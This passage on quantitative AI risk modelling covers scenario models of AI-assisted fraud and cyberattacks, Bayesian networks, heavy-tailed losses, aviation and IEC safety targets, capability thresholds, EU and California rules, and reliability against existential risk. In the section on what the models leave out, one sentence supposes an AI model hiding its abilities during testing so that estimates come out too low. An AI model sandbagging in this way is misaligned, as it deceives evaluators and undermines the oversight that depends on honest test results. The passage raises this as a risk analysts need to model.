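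The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Critics attacked the study's assumptions and calculations for years, but later studies of American reactors kept the approach.

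These trees work better for reactors than for general-purpose AI systems, which have no separate parts to list and too many uses to cover. Anyone drawing a tree for such a system has to choose a narrower question first.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with the misuse of AI. Its six-step method estimates the yearly harm from one type of attack, including how much of that harm AI adds (the uplift). The team, from SaferAI, developed the method on cyberattacks, but gangs that try to defraud shops with refund agents are a simpler example.

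The first step is to choose scenarios, each defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks, combining existing lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 scenarios, far too many to model. The team dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favoured scenarios that were common in past records or where AI could help most.

In the second step, the team splits each scenario into four quantities:

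yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The team estimates the probability of success through a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before. Experts can match a short step to evidence more easily than a long one. But a very detailed chain may omit routes that an expert would have included in a single overall estimate, so the team stops splitting once an expert can estimate each step.

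The third step uses past incidents and other statistics to set a baseline without AI. Suppose 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs a shop $1,500. The baseline loss is then $30,000 a year. To test its review process, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one expert, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

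There is little direct evidence of how much AI helps real attackers, so the fourth step is to choose indirect evidence. The team uses benchmark scores because benchmarks are cheap to run and work on any model. The benchmark's tasks should resemble the step the analyst wants to estimate, and the best models should still score well below perfect.

The fifth step turns benchmark scores into values for the four quantities. No data set links the two, so the team relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements that the nuclear industry also uses. For each of about five benchmark tasks, an expert imagines an AI model that can reliably solve that task and all easier ones, but nothing harder. The expert estimates, for example, how often an attack would succeed if the attackers had that model. Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and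 the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. As in the Delphi survey of AI risks, the experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates. One scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

The sixth step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. The team fits a probability distribution to each answer. A computer then runs many rounds, each using only one expert's answers. In each round, it draws a random value from each of that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly harm. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic about everything.

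For quantities without a natural upper limit, the team uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose an expert thinks that a gang with AI would most likely make 80 attempts a year, and certainly between 40 and 240. The mean is (40 + 320 + 240) / 6 = 100 attempts. Multiplying best guesses would therefore underestimate the harm when experts see more room for bad surprises than for good ones.

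The next table completes the example with average values for the other quantities.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Factor in the risk equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | hazard and exposure |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 100 | hazard and exposure |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | vulnerability |
| Damage per success | $1,500 | $2,000 | vulnerability |
| Yearly harm | $30,000 | $180,000 | risk |

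None of the four quantities more than doubles, but the harm rises sixfold and the uplift is $150,000 a year.

The number of attempts combines hazard and exposure, so the model doesn't separate an increase in gangs from an increase in the shops they can reach. The probability of success is part of vulnerability, although in this example it rises because the gangs have better tools rather than because the shops have weaker defences. Treating those tools as a greater hazard as well would count them twice.

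### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They compared attackers with little or no AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the study's two benchmarks.

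The best AI of 2025 raised the estimated yearly harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical model raised the estimates further. A quantity that accounted for much of the rise in one scenario could matter little in another. The team measured each quantity's contribution by the logarithm of the factor by which it grew. In the fraud example, attempts per gang double while total harm rises sixfold, so the increase in attempts accounts for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the rise.

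Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by top-level attackers and ransomware against large companies. According to the estimators, AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. But the team also found a statistical cause. The estimates with AI often had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. For example, a baseline estimate with a most likely value of 2 and a range of 1 to 21 might have a mean of 5. If the estimate with AI has a most likely value of 3 and a range of 2 to 4, its mean is 3, so the most likely value has risen by half while the mean has fallen by 40%. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

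The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to make the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, and had it play five experts with different backgrounds. For the remaining scenario, ransomware against small companies, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. That scenario alone required 50 estimates per round from each of them.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less harm from a more capable AI model.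 The results for the eight other scenarios may therefore be too low.

The human experts also disagreed, mainly about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Their estimates of these quantities spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same value for every level of AI. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group average, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. An expert's stated confidence therefore didn't reliably show how much the others agreed, and the whole group could still be wrong.

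Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The links between benchmark scores and harm may be more useful than the 2025 figures, because an analyst can enter a newer model's scores without consulting the experts again. This stops working once models can solve every task in the benchmark.

### A network that includes defences

The nine models do not cover how defenders might respond to AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that includes defences. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its possible states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. In the paper's example, the variables include how well AI writes and how well a company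 filters its email, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious message.

A small network for the refund fraud might have the gang's skill pointing to both of the shop's defences.

| | Skilled gangs | Unskilled gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 10% | 90% |
| Deceive the agent | 40% | 5% |
| Then get past staff | 50% | 20% |
| Succeed overall | 20% | 1% |

If skilled gangs make 10% of attempts and succeed in 20% of them, while other gangs succeed in 1% of theirs, then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9% of all attempts succeed. Multiplying the average chances of passing each of the two defences would give only 2.0%, because it ignores the fact that skilled gangs are better at passing both.

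The shop can also reason backwards from the outcome of an attempt to the gang's skill. Before a gang's first attempt, the shop puts the chance that the gang is skilled at 10%. If the attempt succeeds, that rises to 0.02 / 0.029, or 69%, and the chance that the gang's next attempt will succeed rises from 2.9% to 14%. An analyst can update a larger network in the same way when a new test result or incident report arrives. The shop can also use the model to estimate the effect of a defence before paying for it. An identity check that halved skilled gangs' chances of getting past staff would cut the overall success rate from 2.9% to 1.9%.

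This flexibility requires somebody to supply many probabilities. A variable with ten others pointing to it, each with two states, needs a table of 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks, and they expect filling in the tables to be the most laborious part. They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data. But the simulations for the nine cyber models used expert judgement, and a network would need much the same judgement. The two methods also overlap, since SaferAI's team combines its estimates in a simplified Bayesian network. The main advantage of a fuller network is that it makes defences and shared causes explicit.

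### A report card with bands

Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision for wider coverage. Assessors rate the likelihood and severity of each path to harm in the broad bands described earlier and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the ratings into a report card for the whole system.

The basic formula that Murray and colleagues describe multiplies the probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the probability that someone misuses that capability if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If the highest plausible value for each probability is ten times the lowest, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest. The true value is unlikely to be at either end, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. An estimate this uncertain can distinguish a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10 million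 risk, but it can't show whether a safeguard has halved the risk.

Wisakanto and colleagues also include harms that build up slowly, such as AI-generated misinformation that erodes trust in institutions. SaferAI's team does not claim that its method works for such harms, which have no clear attacker, attempt or moment of success.

| | Scenario models | Bayesian network | Report card |
|---|---|---|---|
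| Main result | distribution of yearly harm | probability of crossing a risk threshold | bands of likelihood and severity |
| Coverage | a few detailed scenarios | a few thresholds | many paths to harm from one AI system |
| Defences | fixed at the start | variables in the network | considered path by path |

A developer could use the report card to find the most worrying paths, and then build a more detailed model for those.

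### When a few events cause most of the harm

Frequent small harms and rare disasters can have the same expected loss. An even chance of losing $2 million in a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million. Many companies could pay $2 million out of their income, but $1 billion would bankrupt most of them. An exceedance curve shows the difference because it gives the probability of losing more than any given amount.

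The curve matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. A common model for this is the power law

P(loss > x) = (s / x)^α,

where s is the smallest loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. Suppose successful attacks of some kind cost at least $1 million each, and α is 1.1. The mean loss is s × α / (α − 1), or $11 million, but 93% of attacks cost less than that. Only 1 attack in 158 costs more than $100 million, yet these attacks account for 63% of the mean. An analyst with records of 20 attacks has an 88% chance of not having seen any of them, and so would probably underestimate the mean.

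A small change in α has a large effect on the mean and a much smaller one on the curve:

| | α = 1.1 | α = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per attack | $11 million | $21 million |
| Chance of more than $10 million | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| Chance of more than $100 million | 0.63% | 0.79% |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 0.050% | 0.071% |

Few data sets could distinguish between these two values of α. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite mean, although every point on the curve is still a valid probability. Real losses have an upper limit, such as the size of the economy. Applying that limit makes the mean finite, but its value then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

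The nine cyber models produce distributions, but not curves of this kind. The experts' ranges express their uncertainty about averages, such as the average damage per attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. A 10% chance that average yearly harm exceeds $1 billion is different from a 10% chance of losing $1 billion next year. The team says its method probably underestimates risk when losses are heavy-tailed, and recommends modelling extreme events separately. It also says decision makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm to an expected value.

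### What the models leave out

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One of their main concerns was that a model built from a few scenarios leaves out the harm from all the others. Many current methods may therefore in effect give lower bounds on risk, which can help with choosing between safeguards but cannot establish that a system is safe.

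Engineers can partly account for causes that nobody has listed by adding a "leak" to an OR gate. If the two known routes to an accident have probabilities of 1% and 2%, the gate gives 2.98%. A leak of 1% raises this to 3.95%. SaferAI's team sets the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledges that some paths are missing. A positive leak would be more realistic, but its size would be little more than a guess.

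The workshop paper also criticises the assumption that the quantities in a model are independent. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling every such link soon becomes impractical, because 5 quantities form 10 pairs and 10 quantities form 45. SaferAI's team deals with part of the problem by making each step conditional on the previous one and on the benchmark score, but it does not model that higher success rates would probably attract more attackers. The estimates could also share an error. If an AI model hides its abilities during testing, for example, all the estimates that rely on its scores will be too low.

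Feedback is harder still to represent. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month whatever happens, and each success attracts 10 further attempts the next month. If p is the success rate, the number of attempts N settles where

N = 1,000 + 10 × p × N.

At a success rate of 3%, there are about 1,430 attempts and 43 successes a month. If better AI doubles the rate to 6%, attempts rise to 2,500 and successes to 150. A static model that kept attempts at 1,430 would predict only 86 successes. The shop would also react, perhaps by checking more refunds, and the gangs would then change their methods. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. Modellers can add a copy of each variable for every time period or simulate individual attackers and defenders, but both require many more estimates. They can instead keep the model static and update it often, although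 the workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

Systems-safety researchers question whether risk models should start from a chain of failures. Nancy Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, where a fault tree listing only broken parts would have missed the cause of the crash. Modellers can reply that a fault tree can also include events other than breakdowns. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* includes STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, among the tools for building scenarios. Analysts can use STPA to find an unsafe interaction, but they still have to get its probability from another source.

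### Thin data and few chances to check

Benchmarks can show that an AI model has a capability, but not how often people will use that capability to do harm. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims often keep attacks secret, and security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. Incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI. As attackers come to use AI routinely, attacks made without it will also become harder to find and use as a baseline.

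Expert judgement fills these gaps, but few people understand both AI and, for example, biological weapons. Simulated experts are cheaper, but they inherit biases from their training data and may be built on the same kind of AI whose risks they are estimating. Some workshop participants were wary of using them. Adding detail to the model does not solve this problem, and if most of the inputs are guesses, it can make the result look more accurate than it is.

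Flood modellers can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but AI risk modellers have no record of AI catastrophes, and their models are meant to help prevent them. They can still test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers compare how far novices get with a task when some have an AI model and others don't. If experts had estimated that AI would double the success rate on that task, the results could show that they were wrong. SaferAI's team hopes to publish such predictions before the studies take place.

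One of the team's models also forecasts a rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks. The team expects the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, so the model will need revising if they see no rise. Even if they do see one, AI may not be the only cause, because criminals' methods and companies' defences will have changed too.

Without such evidence, modellers can check how sensitive a result is to its inputs, or compare several models built on different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between the models is encouraging, unless they all contain the same mistake.

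### Using a model before trusting its numbers

Modellers reply that building a risk model is useful even before its numbers are reliable. According to Jackson and colleagues, this clarifies assumptions and reveals missing evidence and critical steps on the path to harm. To draw its fault tree, for example, the refund shop has to ask whether staff catch frauds as often as honest errors. If nobody has kept separate records, the shop has found a gap in its evidence before calculating anything. The workshop participants recommended recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, so that modellers know what to revise when, say, a much more capable AI model comes out.

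This reply is a convincing case for drawing the tree, but it does not by itself justify adding numbers. The argument for numbers is that they make disagreements specific. Two experts may both say that AI will "significantly" increase attacks when one means by 20% and the other means tenfold. In the cyber study, the nine experts' estimates differed much more on the number of attackers and the damage per attack than on the chance of success, which suggests that better data on the first two would help most.

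Comparisons between safeguards can also be correct when the estimated total is far off. When a model multiplies its quantities, halving any one of them halves the harm, whatever the others are. Suppose one model puts the yearly harm from an attack at $100 million and another at $1 billion. In both, a safeguard that halves the success rate prevents more harm than one that reduces the damage by a tenth. But whether the first safeguard is worth buying may depend on the total. If it costs $80 million a year, it costs more than the $50 million it saves in one model and less than the $500 million it saves in the other. A developer who wants to show that the harm is below a fixed limit also needs the total, and an estimate that leaves out unknown paths may be too low.

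## Setting safety targets and dividing them among the factors

A risk model estimates harm from rates of failure and use. A safety target is a stated upper limit on risk or on a failure rate. Someone with a target can work backwards from the harm people will accept to how often the system may fail. Civil aviation has done this since the 1960s.

### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the limit on catastrophic failures to the British rules for Concorde. The British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. It reasoned that the systems of a new aircraft should do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities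 of every possible failure was impractical, so the regulator supposed that an aircraft has no more than 100 "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European rules, gives the same derivation and states that the figure of about 100 conditions was chosen "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300, each could meet its own limit while the total was three times too high.

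Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect on people | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limits apply to the hazard rate, and they are stricter the more harm a failure would do. Exposure enters only through the unit, because the limits are set per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 100,000 hours and their systems only just meet the overall limit of 10⁻⁷, those systems will cause about ten catastrophic accidents. A fleet ten times as large would have about 100. A limit per hour protects each passenger equally well however large the fleet is, but it does not cap the total number of accidents.

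The FAA warns that the probability values are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. Because complex software can't be tested exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned series of checks on the requirements, design and code that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows. Aviation's safety record is therefore evidence for the number and these rules together, so an AI developer who adopted only the number could not expect the same results.

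### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, also starts from a tolerable level of risk. It applies to safety functions, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers divide the accident rate without the function by the rate they can tolerate. The result is the risk reduction they need, and it determines which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) the function must meet. In an example from the standard's publisher (IEC, 2022), a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without the function. Reducing the risk by a factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years.

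The table combines IEC's bands with the failure probabilities in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

| Level | Risk reduction | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The refund shop's staff miss 30% of wrong payments, so their checks reduce the risk by a factor of 3.3. Adding the AI checker that catches half of what they miss would raise the factor to 6.7, which is still too little for SIL 1, the lowest level.

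The boundaries between levels are conventions. Peter Ladkin says that there is no theoretical reason for the powers of ten and that they came from the aviation rules, in a post reproduced in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Daniels, 2024), a message to a system-safety mailing list.

Khlaaf objects to failure rates for software because software fails systematically, through design flaws, and not at random. The objection applies to numerical targets too. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software as if its failures were random. According to IEC, systematic failures were the reason for creating integrity levels. In a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, the specification was the main cause in 44% of cases, and more than 60% of the failures were built in before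 the system entered service. Developers can use a target to decide how much care a function needs even when nobody can measure whether the finished software meets it, but the target does not show that the software is safe, which is Khlaaf's point.

### Working backwards from six errors a month

Suppose the refund shop will accept an average of 6 uncaught errors a month, instead of the 30 it has when staff miss 30% of every kind of error. The agent's permitted error rate is then

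r = 6 / (50,000 × 0.3) = 0.0004,

or 1 wrong payment in 2,500 requests. This is 3.4 nines, and by the 3/n rule the shop would need about 7,500 requests without an error to show it with 95% confidence. Changing the other factors changes both the limit and the length of the test:

| Situation | Permitted error rate | Nines | Failure-free requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 requests, 30% of errors uncaught | 0.0004 | 3.4 | 7,500 |
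| Half as many requests | 0.0008 | 3.1 | 3,750 |
| Staff miss 15% instead of 30% | 0.0008 | 3.1 | 3,750 |
| Staff miss 52.5%, as in the costly case | 0.00023 | 3.6 | 13,100 |
| The costly case, with unusual requests sent to staff | 0.00053 | 3.3 | 5,600 |

Halving the exposure doubles the permitted error rate and halves the required test length. A shop that can't run a long test could therefore start with fewer requests.

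In the costly case, the limit of 0.00023 holds only if the developers reduce errors on routine and unusual requests in the same proportion. If all the remaining errors were on unusual requests, staff would miss 75% of them and the limit would fall to 0.00016. Sending the unusual requests to staff would remove only a tenth of the agent's work but make the target much easier to reach. The agent's error rate on routine requests would have to fall by about half, from 0.001 to 0.00053, whereas if the agent kept handling both kinds, its overall rate would have to fall almost ninefold, from 0.002 to 0.00023. The shop would still have to count any errors its staff made on the unusual requests towards the 6.

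It also matters whether the target is an average or a monthly limit. If errors are independent, a shop that averages 6 uncaught errors a month will have more than 6 in about 39% of months. To stay at 6 or below in 95% of months, it needs an average of about 3.3, which means an error rate of 0.00022. The miss rate is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the error rate that gives an average of 6 is between 0.0006 and 0.0003, and a cautious shop would use 0.0003.

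More kinds of safeguard can help meet a target set in dollars than a limit on the number of errors, because recovering money after an error reduces the loss but not the error count. Six uncaught errors at $120 each cost $720. If the shop later recovers 60% of the money, as in the earlier example, it can meet a $720 limit with an error rate of 0.001.

The factors of a single hazard multiply, so the improvements the shop assigns to them should multiply to the total it needs. Going from 30 uncaught errors to 6 takes a fivefold reduction, which the shop could achieve by cutting the agent's error rate by a factor of 2.5 and the staff's miss rate by a factor of 2. In nines, that is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The risks from separate hazards add, so the shop should divide the limit among them, for example by allowing 4 uncaught misreadings and 2 uncaught frauds a month. Aviation's hundredfold division also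 splits a limit among separate hazards.

### A budget for data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, also divide a limit by addition, but among the parts of an AI system. They define risk as the expected harm over a stated period and write

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model).

Each part has its own budget, and the budgets add up to the total the organisation will accept.

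CENTRY is designed to monitor a system throughout its use. It predicts the system's next interaction with its surroundings and measures how far the actual interaction differs from the prediction. It then infers which parts may explain the difference, updates its estimate of the risk from each, and can restrict the system's data or computing power or change its model. It treats the system as a black box, so it needs only a record of the system's inputs and outputs and a way to intervene.

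Separate budgets are stricter than one total. Suppose the refund shop divides its $720 into $400 for data, $120 for hardware and $200 for the model. If the estimated risks are $450, $50 and $50, the total of $550 is within the $720, but the data risk exceeds its $400 budget, so under CENTRY the shop would need to act. This could give the shop an early warning of a problem with its records, but it could also make the shop pay for a repair it doesn't need.

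Addition works less well when harm occurs only if two causes are present. Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount only when the database contains an old returns policy and the model fails to notice the date. Fixing either problem would prevent the whole loss, so there is no single correct way to divide it between data and model. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this and present the split as a practical tool for diagnosis and budgeting. They do not claim that the parts are causally independent or that observing behaviour is enough to determine each one's share.

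The three budgets also leave out how many people use the system and how well humans oversee it, although the framework allows for further components. If the number of requests doubled, the expected harm would double, and CENTRY would have to attribute the increase to data, hardware or the model, even though none of these had changed. CENTRY also estimates harm instead of observing it directly, so its guarantees that risk stays within budget depend on those estimates being well calibrated.

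### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly base their safety thresholds on what a model can do, rather than on how much harm they expect it to cause. A capability threshold might be the ability to give a novice meaningful help with making a biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must add specified safeguards or withhold the model. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help.

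Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. The study assessed written commitments, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

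Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of control. For example, if a model scores above a set level on a test of hacking skill, its safeguards must block a set share of attempts at misuse. A risk model should explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk within the company's tolerance. Without that link, a capability threshold limits part of the hazard and leaves out exposure and vulnerability.

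The fraud example from the previous section shows what can go wrong. Suppose a developer decides that fraud by gangs using its model may cost shops at most $120,000 a year. With 30 gangs, 100 attempts each and $2,000 per success, the permitted success rate is

120,000 / (30 × 100 × 2,000) = 2%.

This is the gangs' success rate without AI, so the model cannot be allowed to make them any more successful. If the number of gangs later doubles, the permitted rate falls to 1%, even though the model is no more capable. A developer that sets a capability threshold this way has to revise it as use grows.

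### Rules in Europe and California

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. A developer that signs it must divide each such risk into tiers, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Before releasing a model in the EU, it must fully assess the risks. If they are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks.

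The code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities and fixed in advance, so a company can't relax its criteria just before a release. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that developers must include a safety margin for gaps in their tests and for the chance that people get around safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later.

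California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a fixed amount of harm instead. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

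| Rule | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability and amount of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical capability threshold | what the model can do | not covered | named only in general terms |
| EU code | tiers based on capabilities | growth in use considered when identifying risks | left to each developer's analysis |
| SB 53 | certain kinds of incident | not limited | more than 50 people or $1 billion per incident |

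SB 53 defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but sets no limit on its probability. A 1 in 100 chance of a billion-dollar incident and a 1 in 100,000 chance could both be "foreseeable and material", though the expected losses are $10 million and $10,000. The definition also counts only harm from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $10 million each would cause $10 billion in losses without meeting it.

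Neither law specifies how to estimate the risk. The EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term and that experts disagree on what qualifies.

### Should the limits be numbers?

One argument for a numerical limit on risk is that every developer already accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues say that if the developer never states that level, outsiders can't easily judge it or notice when it rises. They also found that some companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. A fixed limit would not depend on how much risk competitors take. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept, and suggests tiers based on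 expected harm, each with its own required safeguards.

The main argument against setting a numerical limit on risk is that nobody can yet estimate the risk precisely enough. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer would need an estimate of 1 in 100,000 to be reasonably sure of meeting the limit. A company under commercial pressure could also adjust uncertain inputs until its estimate fell below the limit.

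Some people would reject any permitted probability for certain harms. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, found in the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, of treating some risks as categorically intolerable and prohibiting their source instead of managing it. A developer can ban its model from giving users instructions for a nerve agent without estimating how many people would die. But because no model refuses perfectly, the developer still has to decide how many failures in testing are too many.

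*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers use a limit on risk to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions, because they are easier to evaluate. Aviation did something similar when it turned an overall accident rate into limits for each failure condition. Any errors in the risk model carry over into the capability thresholds, but the reasoning is open to inspection, and developers know which assumptions to check when use of the AI model grows. For now, this seems better than either setting capability thresholds without a risk limit or basing a release decision on a single uncertain probability.

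### Can any number of nines be enough for existential risk?

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that most systems have a level of reliability beyond which their risks are acceptable, but that there is no such level for existential risks, because humanity cannot tolerate permanent failure even once. They also argue that each additional nine of reliability stays valuable because it makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, as in the earlier calculation.

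The second claim is correct under its assumptions, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call simplistic. It depends on AI being the only existential risk and on judging outcomes by the average lifetime of civilisation. The table shows what happens if other existential risks add up to 1 in 10,000 a year, and if the aim is to survive the next century.

| Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Average lifetime, AI risk only | Average lifetime with other risks | Chance that AI causes no catastrophe in 100 years |
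|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 99 years | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 909 years | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 9,091 years | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 years | 9,901 years | 99.99% |

With other risks present, the first extra nine multiplies the average lifetime by about nine, but the last lengthens it by only 9%. Once the risk from AI is much smaller than the other risks, people would gain more by working on those. Returns also diminish steeply over a single century. The first extra nine raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe by about 54 percentage points, the next by 8.5 and the one after that by 0.9, though even 0.9 percentage points is a great deal when everyone's life is at stake.

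The claim also depends on the danger recurring every year. If the danger came from a single decision, such as whether to release one system, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% would remove 0.9 percentage points of risk, and cutting it further to 0.01% would remove only 0.09.

The claim that no level of reliability is sufficient can't be a rule for deciding whether to release a system, because Hendrycks and Mazeika say that zero risk is impossible. The rule would also forbid a system that greatly reduced other dangers. Suppose a system would eliminate other existential risks of 1 in 10,000 a year, but releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Each year of further safety work adds one nine of reliability, which cuts that chance tenfold. Delaying release by a year is worthwhile, because it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 9 in 10,000 and exposes people to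 the other risks of only 1 in 10,000. A second year's delay would reduce the chance by just 0.9 in 10,000, slightly less than the risk of waiting. In this example, the system is reliable enough to release once the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and that threshold depends on the size of the other risks.

A more defensible version is that the search for cheap ways to reduce existential risk should continue even after a limit on it has been met. Similarly, British safety regulators require employers to make ordinary risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

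Governments would need to set a limit on the risk. If they allowed AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent catastrophe over a century, the annual limit would be about 1 in 100,000. If ten developers shared this equally, each developer's limit would be 1 in a million a year; with twenty, it would be half that. By the 3/n rule, showing that one developer met the limit of 1 in a million would take about three million years without a catastrophe.

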